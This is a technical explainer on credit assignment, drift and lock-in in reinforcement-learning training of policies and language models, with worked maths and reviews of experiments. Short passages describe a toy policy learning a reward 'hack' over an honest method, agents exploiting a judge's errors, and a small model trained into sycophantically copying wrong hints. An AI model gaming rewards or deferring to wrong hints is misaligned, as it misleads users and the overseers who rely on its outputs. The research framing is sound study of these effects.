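Another approach works backwards from the result. Harutyunyan, Dabney and colleagues (2019), in *Hindsight Credit Assignment*, train a network to estimate h, the probability that the agent took an action given the state it reached later. They compare this with π, the probability the policy gave the action at the time, and weight each later reward by

$$\frac{h(a \mid s, \text{later state})}{\pi(a \mid s)} - 1$$

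Suppose the program pushes its pawn in 20% of all games from some position and in 20% of the games from that position that reach a winning endgame. The ratio is 1, so the weight is zero and the push gets no credit for those wins. *Towards Practical Credit Assignment for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), which takes up the method, states that it does not update actions that have no effect.

Harutyunyan and colleagues tested this in a small task where the first choice decides the final reward and random rewards arrive in between. Their method was less affected by the noise than a standard policy gradient. A variant that conditions on the total return instead of a later state did no better than the standard method, because the total return includes those random rewards.

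It is difficult to learn h from limited data. Suppose the policy takes an irrelevant option half the time, but five of eight won games happen to include it. An estimate from those games alone is 62.5%, so the option still gets credit, and the original mistake recurs in the network that estimates h. Mesnard and colleagues found that both hindsight variants struggled in the key-and-apples game even without the random apple values, possibly because they depend so heavily on these learned estimates.

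Mesnard and colleagues propose instead to estimate how lucky the agent was and subtract that from the return. In their example, Alice plays football badly but wins because her teammate Megan turns out to be excellent. An ordinary baseline is the result expected with an average teammate, so the win exceeds it and strengthens all of Alice's mistakes. A baseline that included Megan's skill, which became clear only during the game, would be close to the actual result, and Alice would get almost no credit. The same idea would suit the shared rewards in Roller Champions.

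The information added to the baseline must not reveal what the agent did. If it does, the method treats the agent's contribution as luck, and in the extreme case the agent learns nothing. Mesnard and colleagues train an extra network to detect such leaks and penalise them. In a simple task with random noise added to the reward, a standard policy gradient performed much worse as the noise increased, while their method was largely unaffected. Their method got worse at very low noise because some information still leaked. In the game with the random apple values, an agent trained with their method quickly and consistently learned to take the key.

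In the 50-choice example, a baseline that accounted for all of the return noise would leave only the effect of the decisive choice. The typical push on an irrelevant choice would fall from 0.52h to about 0.13h. If the baseline also accounted for the decisive choice, which an irrelevant choice doesn't influence, the push would fall to zero.

*Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment* (2026) tests a related method in a 100-step task where the first choice leads to either a skill branch, where the last action determines the reward, or a luck branch, where a coin flip does. The method compares outcomes under different actions while keeping the random noise the same, so the noise cancels. It beat every alternative when the reward noise had a standard deviation of 3, but the ranking was different at lower noise. This suggests that the method's added complexity is worthwhile mainly when luck dominates.

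*Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) shows a language model how an attempt turned out and uses the model's estimate of how likely each action was, given that outcome. This needs no separately trained network. But Zhang warns that knowing the outcome is not enough to separate luck from a real contribution. A model told that an attempt succeeded may produce plausible reasons why each step helped.

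### Steps and turns in language models

A language model can restart from any point in its own answer, so each step's credit can be estimated directly. VinePPO, introduced by Kazemnejad and colleagues, generates nine new continuations from the end of each reasoning step by default and counts how many reach the right answer. The step's credit is the change in this success rate from before the step to after it. This removes most of the credit for steps that didn't change the model's chance of success, and it doesn't rely on a critic.

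Nine continuations give only a rough estimate of the chance of success, so some noise remains. If the true chance is 50%, an irrelevant step gets a random credit with a standard deviation of about 0.24, compared with 0.5 when the whole answer shares one result. The noise shrinks as the chance of success approaches 0% or 100%. Accuracy rose as the number of continuations went from one to three to nine, as expected if more continuations reduce the noise.

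VinePPO's extra sampling made each round of training up to five times slower for a 1.1-billion-parameter model and up to twice as slow for a 7-billion-parameter one. Even so, the smaller model matched PPO's best accuracy in a ninth of the training steps and a third of the time, and the larger one did so in just over a third of the steps and about two-thirds of the time. VinePPO also beat GRPO. The PPO and VinePPO runs differed only in how they estimated values, so comparing them gives some of the clearest evidence that better credit assignment improves training, at least for mathematics with answers that a program can check.

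Agents that use tools are harder to restart because a web page or database may have changed. GiGPO, a 2025 method, instead looks for situations that came up more than once in the attempts already collected. *TRCA* (2026) explains that GiGPO compares the actions taken from the same situation and needs no extra attempts. This comparison keeps an action from getting credit for a good start that came before it.

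Step-level comparisons can still credit an action for luck that came afterwards. In an example from *AdaStep* (2026), GiGPO assigned the same correct action +3.33 in a short attempt and −1.51 in a longer one, only because of what the agent happened to do next. *AdaStep* adjusts how much weight these comparisons get, and it assigned 1.07 and 0.35 instead. Both values now have the right sign, but one is still about three times the other. Pooling more attempts should reduce the difference further. *Back to the Definition* pools attempts by joining them into a graph of shared situations, and proves that its credit approaches the true advantage as the estimated values become accurate.

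Other methods use a model or a learned scorer to judge individual steps and can remove credit from those that look useless. But an agent can exploit a judge's consistent errors, just as it can exploit a grader's. *ProCAP* (2026) requires its turn-level corrections to average to zero so that they move credit between turns without changing the overall reward, but this does not address the judge's errors.

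Reported gains from finer-grained credit vary widely. *Enhancing Bug-Exposing Test Generation via Step-Level Credit Assignment and Self-Distillation* (2026) trained a model to write software tests that trigger a bug and state the correct output. Crediting each step separately raised the share of tests that did both from 25.2% with GRPO to 27.7%. It also beat versions that merged the step scores into one advantage for the whole attempt, so the improvement did not come only from having a step scorer. Zhang lists larger figures for two other methods. SPRO, which removes a step and measures how much less likely the right answer becomes, reportedly had 3.4 times the training efficiency of GRPO. AgentPRM, which trains a critic for whole turns, reportedly had eight times the sample efficiency of methods that train a step scorer by sampling continuations. These results come from different tasks and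 comparisons, so they do not show which method is best.

### Sparse rewards

Assigning credit more precisely does little to help an agent that almost never reaches the reward. Vastola and Rajan (2026), in *Spatial but Not Temporal Reward Sparsity Drives Slow Policy Learning*, distinguish two problems that are usually both called reward sparsity. Rewards are spatially sparse if few actions earn them, and temporally sparse if they arrive only after a long sequence of actions. In their mathematical model, an agent chooses a series of velocities and gets most of its reward for finishing close to a target.

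Learning time rose exponentially as the target became harder to hit, either because the agent started farther away or because it moved in more dimensions. Dividing the episode into more time steps did not cause this slowdown. The agent first learned to reach the target, then spent a fairly short phase straightening its path. Adjusting the amount of exploration to the remaining error made learning time grow cubically with distance instead of exponentially.

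This only appears to conflict with the idea that long episodes make credit assignment harder, because the model leaves out the cause of that difficulty. Vastola and Rajan assume a small learning rate and so many episodes that every update equals its average. The average update to an irrelevant choice is zero, so spurious credit cannot appear. Every velocity in their task also affects where the agent ends up, so the decision density is 1. At that density, Pernot and Retault found no difference in training speed between whole-episode and turn-level credit. Together, the two papers suggest that a long episode makes learning harder when most of its actions are irrelevant and the batches are small, and that a late reward does much less harm by itself.

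The crooked path in the model is also useless behaviour, but it comes from the agent's random starting settings rather than from lucky rewards. It straightens only because the reward includes a small penalty for effort, and it takes longer to straighten when the penalty is lower. With no penalty, the detours are permanent under the model's equations, because a crooked path that reaches the target earns as much as a straight one.

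## Whether accidental gains cancel out or become fixed

Random changes to the strength of a useless habit average to zero, but in a single long training run they can add up and leave the habit much stronger or weaker than it was at the start.

### Drift between two equally good options

Suppose that at move 12 the chess program chooses between two useless moves, the pawn push and a knight retreat, and wins equally often after either. A softmax policy gives each move a probability proportional to e^θ, where θ is the move's score. The push therefore has probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), where z is its log-odds.

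After a game with advantage A, the update raises the score of the move played by hA times one minus its probability, where h is the step size. It lowers the other score by the same amount. The log-odds therefore change by

$$\Delta z = \begin{cases} +2hA(1-p) & \text{after a push, which has probability } p\\ -2hAp & \text{after a retreat, which has probability } 1-p\end{cases}$$

The average change is zero, as for any irrelevant choice, because p(1 − p) − (1 − p)p = 0. The variance is

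$$4h^2s^2\left[p(1-p)^2+(1-p)p^2\right]=4h^2s^2\,p(1-p)$$

where s, the advantage noise, is the square root of the average of A². No term pulls z back to its starting value, so each random change adds to the previous ones. This is neutral drift.

Suppose h = 0.1 and s = 1. This value of s suits GRPO, which divides by the spread of the group's rewards and so makes the average squared advantage 1 whenever a group has mixed results. At even odds, one game moves the log-odds by about 0.1 in either direction. After 400 single-game updates, the typical spread is somewhat less than 0.1 × √400 = 2, because movement slows as p leaves 50%. A log-odds lead of 2 means that the program pushes the pawn 88% of the time. If each update averages 100 games, the typical spread after 400 updates is at most 0.2, and a lead of 0.2 means that the program pushes the pawn 55% of the time.

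Smaller steps also reduce the spread. For a fixed amount of learning, measured as the step size h times the number of updates, the spread is proportional to the square root of the ratio of h to the batch size. Cutting h to 0.01 and making 4,000 single-game updates would reduce the spread from 2 to about 0.6.

Even a habit followed 55% of the time can matter, because many systems always take their most likely option after training. The program would then push the pawn every time. In *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) trained small language models to mix two behaviours and noticed that always taking the most likely output appeared to magnify small imbalances in the mixture.

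Drift stops when rewards stop varying. Once a GRPO-trained model answers a prompt correctly on every attempt, that prompt no longer changes the model's habits, although updates from other prompts still can.

### Why a chance lead lasts

Once the program chooses the push 99% of the time, another game with the push changes the log-odds by only 0.002A. A game with the retreat changes them by almost 0.2A, but the program plays the retreat in only one game in a hundred. The typical change per game is therefore about 0.02, compared with 0.1 at even odds. The log-odds take about 100 games to drift by one unit at even odds, 2,500 at 99% and 25,000 at 99.9%.

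*Stochastic Gradient Succeeds for Bandits* (2024) derives a similar bound for any number of options. (A bandit is a task in which the same choice is repeated many times.) The average squared size of an update is at most a constant times the probability of choosing any option other than the most likely one, so updates shrink as the policy approaches certainty.

In this model, a lead is still never strictly permanent. The log-odds can't settle at a finite value, because noise is present at every such value. By a standard theorem, a process with no average drift and steps of limited size either settles or eventually swings arbitrarily far in both directions, so endless training would reverse every lead. But a reversal can take far longer than any real training run. In practice, one of several equally rewarded behaviours can therefore become locked in, meaning it is so common that the others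 are rarely sampled.

Rad and colleagues compare the randomness in GRPO to genetic drift, in which a gene variant with no effect on survival spreads or disappears by chance. As in the derivation above, the noise in their model shrinks with the square root of the number of attempts per prompt and vanishes as p approaches 0 or 1. But the comparison is imperfect near these extremes. They write the random changes in p as proportional to the square root of p(1 − p), as for gene frequencies, which would allow an option to disappear altogether. Under the softmax rule derived here, the changes are proportional to p(1 − p) raised to the power 3/2, so they fade faster, and no option's probability ever reaches zero.

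### A third, worse option

Now suppose the program can also blunder at move 12, which makes it less likely to win. With many small steps and large batches, the noise becomes negligible and each score follows its average update:

$$\frac{d\theta_i}{dt}=\pi_i\,(r_i-\bar R)$$

Here π is the option's probability, r is its average reward and R̄ is the average reward of the whole policy. A score thus changes in proportion to both the option's advantage and how often the program plays it. The push and the retreat both earn the best reward, r*, so the log-odds between them obey

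$$\frac{dz}{dt}=(\pi_{\text{push}}-\pi_{\text{retreat}})\,(r^*-\bar R)$$

As long as the blunder has any probability, R̄ is below r* and the second factor is positive. If the push is more common than the retreat, the first factor is positive too, so z rises. It can't return to zero, because it rises at every positive value. The more common of two equally good moves therefore keeps gaining probability relative to the other, even without noise.

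This proof comes from Geodesic, an AI alignment research group, which calls the effect "rich-get-richer". Barzdukas and colleagues had proved the same effect earlier, using v = e^(−θ) for each option. For two equally rewarded options, the difference between their v values stays constant. The ratio of the push's probability to the retreat's is 1 plus this difference divided by the push's v, which keeps falling.

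Barzdukas and colleagues leave open whether the retreat keeps some lasting share. A second conserved quantity, the total of the scores, settles the question. This total is fixed because the updates to the scores add up to zero, as Lattimore (2026) also notes for the noisy version in *A Diffusion Analysis of Policy Gradient for Stochastic Bandits*. Since the blunder's score falls without limit, the two good moves' scores must together rise without limit. But the retreat's v always exceeds the push's by the same positive amount, which puts a ceiling on the retreat's score. The push's score must therefore rise without limit, and the push's probability approaches 100%.

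These two constants also fix the shares at every stage, however large the difference in reward. Suppose the program starts with the push at 5%, the retreat at 4% and the blunder at 91%:

| Blunder | Push | Retreat | Push-to-retreat ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 91% (start) | 5% | 4% | 1.25 |
| 50% | 31% | 19% | 1.6 |
| 10% | 65% | 25% | 2.6 |
| 1% | 84% | 15% | 5.8 |
| 0.1% | 94% | 6% | 16 |

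An action's lead of one percentage point grows until that action dominates, mostly as a by-product of learning to avoid the blunder. The later stages are slow because the effect is proportional to the blunder's remaining probability.

The effect occurs only when all three moves compete in a single choice. If the program first decides whether to blunder and then chooses between push and retreat using a separate set of scores, the two-option result applies and there is only drift. A real network falls between these cases because its choices share weights. The three-option case is probably the better model of complete solution strategies in a language model, where several correct approaches and many incorrect ones compete to answer the same prompt.

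The effect reverses among equally bad options. The more common of two bad moves loses probability faster, because the program plays it more often and each play lowers its score. Rad and colleagues find the same thing in GRPO, where the probability left on incorrect answers spreads out evenly while the probability on correct answers concentrates on a few of them.

The update rule also matters. Natural policy gradient rescales each update so that a rare option's score moves as fast as a common one's. Barzdukas and colleagues show that the probabilities then follow the replicator equation from evolutionary game theory, under which the ratio between the probabilities of two equally rewarded options stays constant.

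### Simulations with sampled updates

In Geodesic's simulations, published in 2026, a policy chose among three actions, two of which shared the highest reward. With exact average updates, whichever of those two had the higher starting probability came to dominate.

Geodesic then started the two actions at equal probability and computed each update from a sample of attempts. The method, RLOO, is equivalent to GRPO with one update per batch and no division by the spread of the rewards. The runs now ended with different policies, and those that happened to sample one good action more often early on tended to keep favouring it. The spread of final policies was narrower with large batches and a low learning rate than with small batches and a high one. The drift formula predicts this direction, but the two settings also differed in the number of steps, so the comparison doesn't show how much of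 the difference came from batch size.

In another simulation, the two actions earned different rewards because an honest approach solved 80% of tasks and a hack always succeeded. When both began equally likely, exact updates led to the hack. When the hack began rare enough, the policy first learned the honest approach and moved to the hack only with much more training. With small batches and large steps, some runs learned the hack from starting points that were safe under exact updates, because they happened to sample it early. The hack's credit was correct, since it did earn more, and chance affected only whether a run found it before training stopped.

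Lochab, Li and Zhang (2026), in *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization*, ran a similar test with GRPO, using a small set of outputs of which three were correct. The policy collapsed onto an arbitrary answer when the starting probabilities were equal, and onto the initially most likely answer when they were unequal. They describe the collapse as irreversible once an answer becomes too rare to sample. An answer with a probability of 0.1% has a 0.8% chance of appearing in a group of eight, and if it doesn't appear, its score doesn't increase. The chance of sampling the answer never reaches zero, but "irreversible" is a reasonable description for a training run of ordinary length.

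*Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) proves that REINFORCE and GRPO eventually put all their probability on one of several equally correct options if the objective has no penalty for moving away from the starting model. Sampling noise gives one option a lead, and the average pull enlarges it. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) also separates the pull from the noise in GRPO, and splits the noise into the effect of which answers the model sampled and the effect of estimating their advantages from a small group.

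These results concern simplified policies that keep a separate score for each option, and Geodesic warns that its toy models don't prove that language models behave the same way. But Lochab and colleagues cite several reports of a matching pattern in language models, which often become more likely to solve a problem on the first attempt but less likely to solve it at least once in many attempts. Drift between equally good solutions would produce this pattern, but so would a difference in how reliably the solutions work.

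### Committing to a worse option

Chance can also settle a policy on an option that earns less. Lattimore's analysis gives the average change in the log-odds of the best option against a rival:

$$h\left[\pi_{\text{rival}}\,\Delta+(\pi_{\text{best}}-\pi_{\text{rival}})\,(r^*-\bar R)\right]$$

Δ is how much lower the rival's reward is than the best option's. The first term always favours the best option. The second is the rich-get-richer effect, which favours the rival whenever the rival is more probable. Suppose the policy chooses the best option 10% of the time and the rival 12% of the time. If the rival's reward is 0.01 below the best option's and the policy's average reward is 0.5 below it, the first term is 0.0012 and the second is −0.01. The average update therefore favours the rival, even when every reward is estimated perfectly.

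If two options start equally likely, only noise can put the better one behind. Lattimore studied a task with two nearly equal options and a larger group of much worse ones. Early in training, noise creates a random lead on the order of the square root of the step size h, and the difference in reward, Δ, contributes about 2Δ. Feedback then multiplies both by the same factor, so chance strongly influences which option wins unless h is no larger than about Δ². For a reward difference of 0.01, that means a step size of around 0.0001. With only two options, a step size just under 0.01 would be enough.

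After the worse option has won, the better one has at most an even chance of regaining half the probability before training ends. Lattimore's proof treats training as a continuous process, but simulations of the ordinary step-by-step algorithm showed the same behaviour. The effect was weaker in simulations with only three options, so it may need several clearly bad options to be this severe.

With unlimited training, the ordinary algorithm does recover. *Small steps no more* (2025) proves that softmax policy gradient finds the best option with probability 1 at any constant step size, provided that no two options have the same average reward. If the program played the same bad move in every game, the combined probability of its other moves would shrink no faster than 1/t, where t is the number of games. The sum of 1/t over all t is infinite, so the program is certain to try another move eventually.

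Faster learning rules lose this protection. *Understanding the Effect of Stochasticity in Policy Optimization* (2021) defines an algorithm's committal rate as how quickly an option's probability approaches 1 if the algorithm samples only that option. It proves that an algorithm can be certain of finding the best option only if this rate is low for the worse ones. Natural policy gradient does not meet this condition when it learns from samples. In a simplified example where each play of a rewarded option doubles its odds, a program that starts from even odds has about a 42% chance of repeating its first choice forever. Natural policy gradient's rescaling prevents the rich-get-richer effect when updates are exact, but it makes premature commitment more likely when they are based on samples.

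This also explains Williams's older result that the simplest version of REINFORCE always settles permanently on one action. That version directly moves the chosen action's probability a fixed fraction of the way towards 1 after each reward. The probability of the other action can then shrink exponentially, so the program may never try it again.

Reducing noise isn't necessarily enough to prevent these failures. Chung, Thomas and colleagues (2020) showed in *Beyond variance reduction* that the amount of noise in the updates and the shape of the objective don't fully determine how such algorithms learn. For example, two baselines can lead to different amounts of exploration even when their updates are equally noisy. Suppose two moves earn 0.7 and 0.6 on average. With a baseline of 0, the worse move has an average advantage of +0.6, so playing it makes the program more likely to repeat it. With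 a baseline of 1, even the better move has an average advantage of −0.3, so the program moves away from whatever it has just played and keeps exploring.

### Small costs

The simplest force against a useless habit is a penalty. If the pawn push reduces the return by c, its log-odds change by −2hcp(1 − p) per update on average. With c = 0.01 and h = 0.1, that is only −0.0005 at even odds. In batches of 100, noise moves the log-odds by about 0.01 per update, 20 times as much. But the penalty always pushes in the same direction, so its total effect grows faster than that of the noise. After 400 updates, both effects are about 0.2 in size, and roughly one run in six still pushes the pawn more than half the time. After 1,600 updates, the penalty has contributed about −0.8 against noise of 0.4, and only about one run in forty still pushes the pawn that often.

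Near even odds, it takes a total of 4s²/c² games for the effect of the penalty c to match the noise, regardless of step size or batch size. With s = 1, that is 40,000 games for a penalty of 0.01 and 4 million for a penalty of 0.001. In a short run, a very small penalty is therefore practically the same as none.

Discounting already supplies a penalty of about this size. With a discount factor of 0.99, a wasted move that delays a win by one turn lowers the return by up to 0.01. Language-model training often doesn't use such a discount, though developers sometimes penalize length.

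A penalty works best before the habit takes hold, because its effect also shrinks with p(1 − p). Ignoring noise, a penalty of 0.01 takes about 54,000 updates to lower the probability of the push from 99% to 50%, and about 500,000 to lower it from 99.9% to 50%. Larger batches don't speed this up, since they change only the noise.

### Entropy bonuses

An entropy bonus adds τ times the policy's entropy, which measures how evenly the policy spreads its probability, to the objective. For two equally rewarded options, the bonus changes the log-odds z by −2hτzp(1 − p) per update. Near even odds, this pulls the policy back toward an even split, more strongly the further it has moved.

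With τ = 0.01, h = 0.1 and batches of 100, the spread of the log-odds levels off at about 0.3, which corresponds to probabilities between roughly 42% and 58%. The bonus takes around 2,000 updates to have much effect. With single-game updates, the same bonus is too weak to keep the policy near even odds. The bonus is also slow to undo lock-in. At a probability of 99.9%, it takes roughly 70,000 updates to remove one unit of log-odds, so it helps more when used from the start of training than when added after lock-in.

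The bonus also changes what the policy converges to. *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (2020) proves that with exact updates and an entropy bonus, every option keeps a probability above zero. In the final policy, each option's probability is proportional to e^(r/τ), so equally rewarded options end up equally likely. The same formula lets a useless habit persist even if it slightly lowers the reward. If the push lowers the reward by 0.01 and τ is also 0.01, the program will still choose it 27% of the time.

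Lochab and colleagues point out that in language models, the bonus can also move probability to incorrect answers. With τ = 0.1 and a reward of 1 for correctness, each incorrect answer gets only about 1/22,000 of the probability of each correct one, but a model can write so many incorrect answers that together they may get a substantial share. The researchers' method instead encourages an even spread among correct answers only. In tests on three models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, it raised the chance of solving a problem at least once in 64 attempts by up to 10 percentage points over GRPO on a set of competition problems, while accuracy on a single attempt stayed competitive. *G²RPO* similarly gives extra credit to correct strategies that the model underuses.

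*Mode collapse in RL may be fueled by the update equation* proposes changing the learning rule so that each action gets only a finite amount of reinforcement, which stops once value predictions are consistent. This should limit how far a repeated, predictable reward can strengthen a habit. Noisy rewards would keep differing from the predictions, however, so they might still cause drift.

### Penalties for leaving the starting model

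Developers of language models often add a KL penalty, which grows as the policy moves away from a reference model, usually the model as it was before reinforcement learning. KL, short for Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures the difference between two probability distributions. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the policy that maximises reward minus β times this penalty:

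$$\pi^*(y)\;\propto\;\pi_0(y)\,e^{R(y)/\beta}$$

π₀(y) is the reference model's probability for answer y, and R(y) is the reward. Two equally rewarded answers get the same multiplier, so their ratio remains what it was in the reference model. *Advantage Matching* (2026) notes that this best policy is unique, and that an entropy bonus is the special case in which the reference gives every option the same probability.

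The penalty now pulls the model towards its starting ratio instead of towards even odds. This counteracts accidental shifts during reinforcement learning but preserves habits the starting model already had. If that model used one of two equally good phrasings 80% of the time, the penalty favours keeping it at 80%.

The penalty can also counter the rich-get-richer effect, because that effect fades as the policy eliminates its worse options, while the penalty acts for as long as the policy differs from its target. But it can be too weak to matter during a real run. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that the penalty only opposes the pressure to collapse and needs careful tuning.

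Papers disagree somewhat about how much diversity the KL penalty guarantees. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that under the penalty every action keeps a probability above zero, provided that the reference model gives it one, and concludes that the penalty prevents collapse. But a probability of one in a million would satisfy the proof. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) shows that with a weak penalty and equal rewards for correct answers, both common settings, the best policy itself tends to concentrate on one kind of answer. Under the formula for that policy, a correct answer that starts out a thousand times as likely as another with the same reward stays a thousand times as likely. Small differences in reward can also concentrate the policy, because a difference of 0.01 with β = 0.001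 multiplies the ratio by about 22,000. A KL penalty is therefore better evidence that training hasn't moved a habit far by accident than that the model has kept several ways of solving a problem.

### Conditions for each outcome

The figures below assume h = 0.1 and s = 1, with a separate score for each option.

| Conditions | Likely outcome for a useless habit |
| --- | --- |
| Every attempt gets the same reward, with a group-average baseline | No change |
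| Equal rewards, 400 updates in batches of 100 | Slight drift, typically to between 45% and 55% |
| Equal rewards, 400 single-sample updates | Wide drift, typically to between about 12% and 88% |
| Equal rewards, with a worse option in the same choice | Lock-in of whichever good option gets ahead |
| A cost of 0.01, starting near even odds | Washing out, which overtakes the noise after about 40,000 samples |
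| A cost of 0.01, starting at 99.9% | Practical lock-in, lasting around 500,000 updates |
| An entropy bonus that is strong relative to the noise | Return towards even odds |
| A KL penalty that is strong relative to the noise | Return towards the starting model's ratio |
| A rule that commits quickly, such as sampled natural policy gradient | Possible permanent lock-in, even of a worse option |

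## Traits that spread because they accompany success

When a useless habit correlates with success, training reinforces it on average in every batch, so more data makes the effect stronger. Chance alone would strengthen the habit in some batches and weaken it in others.

Suppose a chess program brings its pieces out early in half of its games, and wins 70% of those games and 50% of the rest. It pushes its rook's pawn at move 12 in 35% of the early-development games and 5% of the others, or 20% of all games. The push never affects the result, yet the program wins 67.5% of the games with the push and only about 58% of the games without it.

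When early development has even odds, one game raises its log-odds by 0.1h on average, where h is the step size, with random variation of about 0.5h. Over 16 games, the total change is +1.6h, give or take 1.9h, so about one such batch in five lowers the log-odds. Over 1,600 games, with h small enough to keep the odds near even, the total is about +160h, give or take 19h, and is almost certainly positive. A larger batch, which Ubisoft's developers chose as the remedy for superstition in Roller Champions, would therefore not help here.

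After about 3,300 games of training with h = 0.01, the program develops its pieces early in 90% of games, and the pawn push has risen from 20% of games to 32%. The push can't rise above 35% this way, because only 35% of games with early development include it.

The push itself still receives zero credit on average, like any irrelevant choice. It spreads only because it accompanies early development, which deserves the credit it gets. The push would spread even if every move were credited perfectly, so precise credit assignment helps less against habits that spread through correlation than against those that spread by chance.

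### The Price equation

Animal breeders see the same effect. The Soviet geneticist Dmitry Belyaev began breeding silver foxes in 1959, selecting only for tameness, but within a few generations the foxes also had spotted coats, floppy ears and curled tails. In 1970 George Price published a general formula for how selection changes the average level of a trait. Soubki and colleagues show that the formula also holds for a model in training, with the model's possible outputs in place of the animals.

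Let P(y) be the probability of output y before an update and P′(y) its probability afterwards. The ratio ω(y) = P′(y)/P(y) is the output's growth. Let s(y) be a score for how much of the trait the output has, and s′(y) the same score after the update. The trait's level T is its average score over all outputs, and it changes by

$$\begin{aligned}\Delta T &= \sum_y P'(y)\,s'(y)-\sum_y P(y)\,s(y)\\ &= \mathbb{E}[\omega s']-\mathbb{E}[s]\\ &= \mathbb{E}[\omega s]-\mathbb{E}[s]+\mathbb{E}[\omega\,(s'-s)]\\ &= \operatorname{Cov}(\omega,s)+\mathbb{E}[\omega\,\Delta s]\end{aligned}$$

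All the averages use the old probabilities. The second line replaces P′ with ωP, and the third adds and subtracts E[ωs]. The last line follows because the new probabilities must add up to 1, which makes the average growth 1. The derivation assumes that no output goes from impossible to possible, which holds for a softmax policy.

The first term, called selection, is the covariance between growth and the trait. It is positive when the outputs that gain probability have more of the trait than average. The second term, transmission, covers changes in the trait score of a given output. It is zero for traits visible in the text, since a flattering answer is equally flattering whichever version of the model wrote it. It can be nonzero for traits inside the network, because an update can change the internal activity that accompanies the same text.

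Suppose a model has four possible outputs for a prompt. Each is correct or wrong, and each may or may not end with a friendly sign-off. The grader checks only correctness. One update multiplies the probability of each correct output by 1.2 and that of each wrong output by 0.8.

| Output | Before | Growth (ω) | After |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correct, with sign-off | 30% | 1.2 | 36% |
| Correct, no sign-off | 20% | 1.2 | 24% |
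| Wrong, with sign-off | 10% | 0.8 | 8% |
| Wrong, no sign-off | 40% | 0.8 | 32% |

Sign-offs rise from 40% of outputs to 44%, which matches the equation. The average of ωs is 0.30 × 1.2 + 0.10 × 0.8 = 0.44, and subtracting the starting level of 0.40 leaves a covariance of 0.04. If 40% of both the correct and the wrong outputs had included a sign-off, the same update would have left the level at 40%.

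If later updates keep treating all correct outputs alike, the wrong ones disappear and the share of outputs with sign-offs levels off at 60%, which was their share of the correct outputs at the start. Under an ordinary softmax policy gradient with a separate score for each output, that share would approach 100%, because the more common of two equally rewarded outputs keeps increasing its lead. Correlation with correctness explains only the first part of that rise, but the selection term includes all of it.

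Transmission can hide selection. Suppose a detector inside the network measures the sign-off, and the update also lowers its reading from 1 to 0.9 on every output with a sign-off. Transmission is then 0.44 × (−0.1) = −0.044, and the average reading falls from 0.40 to 0.396 even though sign-offs have become more common.

The equation is an identity, so it holds whatever made the outputs more probable. The covariance is positive if a lucky batch raises the probability of outputs with sign-offs, and also if the grader has a hidden bias toward them. Soubki and colleagues count a trait as a hitchhiker if the reward does not explicitly target it and its average selection over a stretch of training differs from zero. Neutral drift would meet this definition in almost any real run. Repeated runs are needed to tell drift from correlation, because drift changes sign from one run to the next and a correlation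 mostly does not. Telling correlation from causation takes an experiment that changes only the trait.

In the toy simulation by Soubki and colleagues, the reward ignores the trait, so the trait cannot cause higher reward. The researchers could also list all 8,192 combinations of prompt and action and compute the equation exactly over 2,000 updates. The result matched the trait's level throughout, as the algebra requires. A language model has too many possible outputs to list, so the covariance has to be estimated from a sample. In the simulation, samples of 64 or more per update gave a final error of at most about 0.005, while smaller samples could be off by 0.024.

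### Copying hints in an arithmetic task

Soubki and colleagues then trained Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a small language model, on multiple-choice sums such as (36 + 22) × 6. Except in a control condition, each prompt included a hint, for example that another person suggested option D. The hints were right 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 90% of the time, depending on the condition. The reward depended only on whether the answer was correct. Each condition had three runs of 100 updates on 16 new questions each, and the model gave eight answers to each question.

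The test for sycophancy (undue deference to the user) used 512 fixed questions, each with two different wrong hints. The score is how much more often the model chose a wrong option when the hint suggested it than when the hint suggested a different wrong option. A model that ignores hints scores 0, even if it guesses or always picks the same letter, and a model that copies every hint scores 1.

The model ended up following almost every wrong hint in one of the three runs with 50% hints, two of the three with 75% and two of the three with 90%. The measure ended near zero in the runs with 10% hints, 25% hints or none. The Price estimate, averaged over the runs in each condition, came within 0.016 of the measured change.

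Copying a hint causes reward in this task, though Soubki and colleagues treat sycophancy here as a trait that the reward does not target. A random guess among four options is right 25% of the time, so a model that can't yet do the sums doubles its score by copying hints that are right half the time. Hints that are right 25% of the time are no better than a guess, and hints that are right 10% of the time are worse. Copying appeared only where it beat guessing. Because changing the behaviour changes the reward, this is closer to reward hacking than to spurious credit, and the toy simulation remains the cleaner demonstration of hitchhiking.

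The split between runs shows an effect of chance. Runs in the same condition differed in their questions, exact hints and sampled answers, and these differences apparently determined whether the model learned to copy or to calculate. With 50% hints, copying was much worse, scoring about 50%, while the models trained without hints learned to answer 99% of the questions correctly. The run that settled on copying may have committed to the worse option, although it might have switched to calculating if training had continued beyond 100 updates.

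Three runs per condition are too few to estimate how often this happens. Two out of three is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 10% to 99%. The evidence for a difference between conditions is stronger. Five of the nine runs with hints that were right at least half the time ended in copying, compared with none of the other nine. Chance alone would produce a split this uneven less than 3% of the time.

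The task also shows why the equation can account for a change without forecasting it. With 50% hints, copying works better than guessing, but it works worse than solving once the model can solve more than half of the sums itself. The covariance early in training therefore doesn't determine even the sign of the covariance later. Soubki and colleagues needed the model from after each step to compute that step's covariance. They present the method as a way to attribute past changes, and say that a forecast would need further assumptions about how the policy and the trait develop.

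### Features inside the network

In the second language-model experiment, Soubki and colleagues looked for hitchhiking in a model's internal activity. They trained Qwen3.5-2B-Base with GRPO for 20 updates on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. They measured the activity with a sparse autoencoder, which breaks the activity in one layer of a network into features, in this case 32,768 of them.

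The experiment tracked 15 features. Before training, five had the strongest positive correlations with correct answers, at around 0.25, and five had the strongest negative ones, at around −0.38. The other five had almost no correlation and served as controls. Training changed only the layers after the one where the features were measured, so a given text always produced the same feature scores and transmission was zero.

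Features that initially correlated positively with success generally rose, and those that correlated negatively generally fell. Most of this change came in the first three to five updates, though accuracy on the training batches kept improving, rising from 16% to 63% overall. Over three runs, the Price estimate of each step's change correlated at 0.98 with the directly measured change, with a slope of 1.02.

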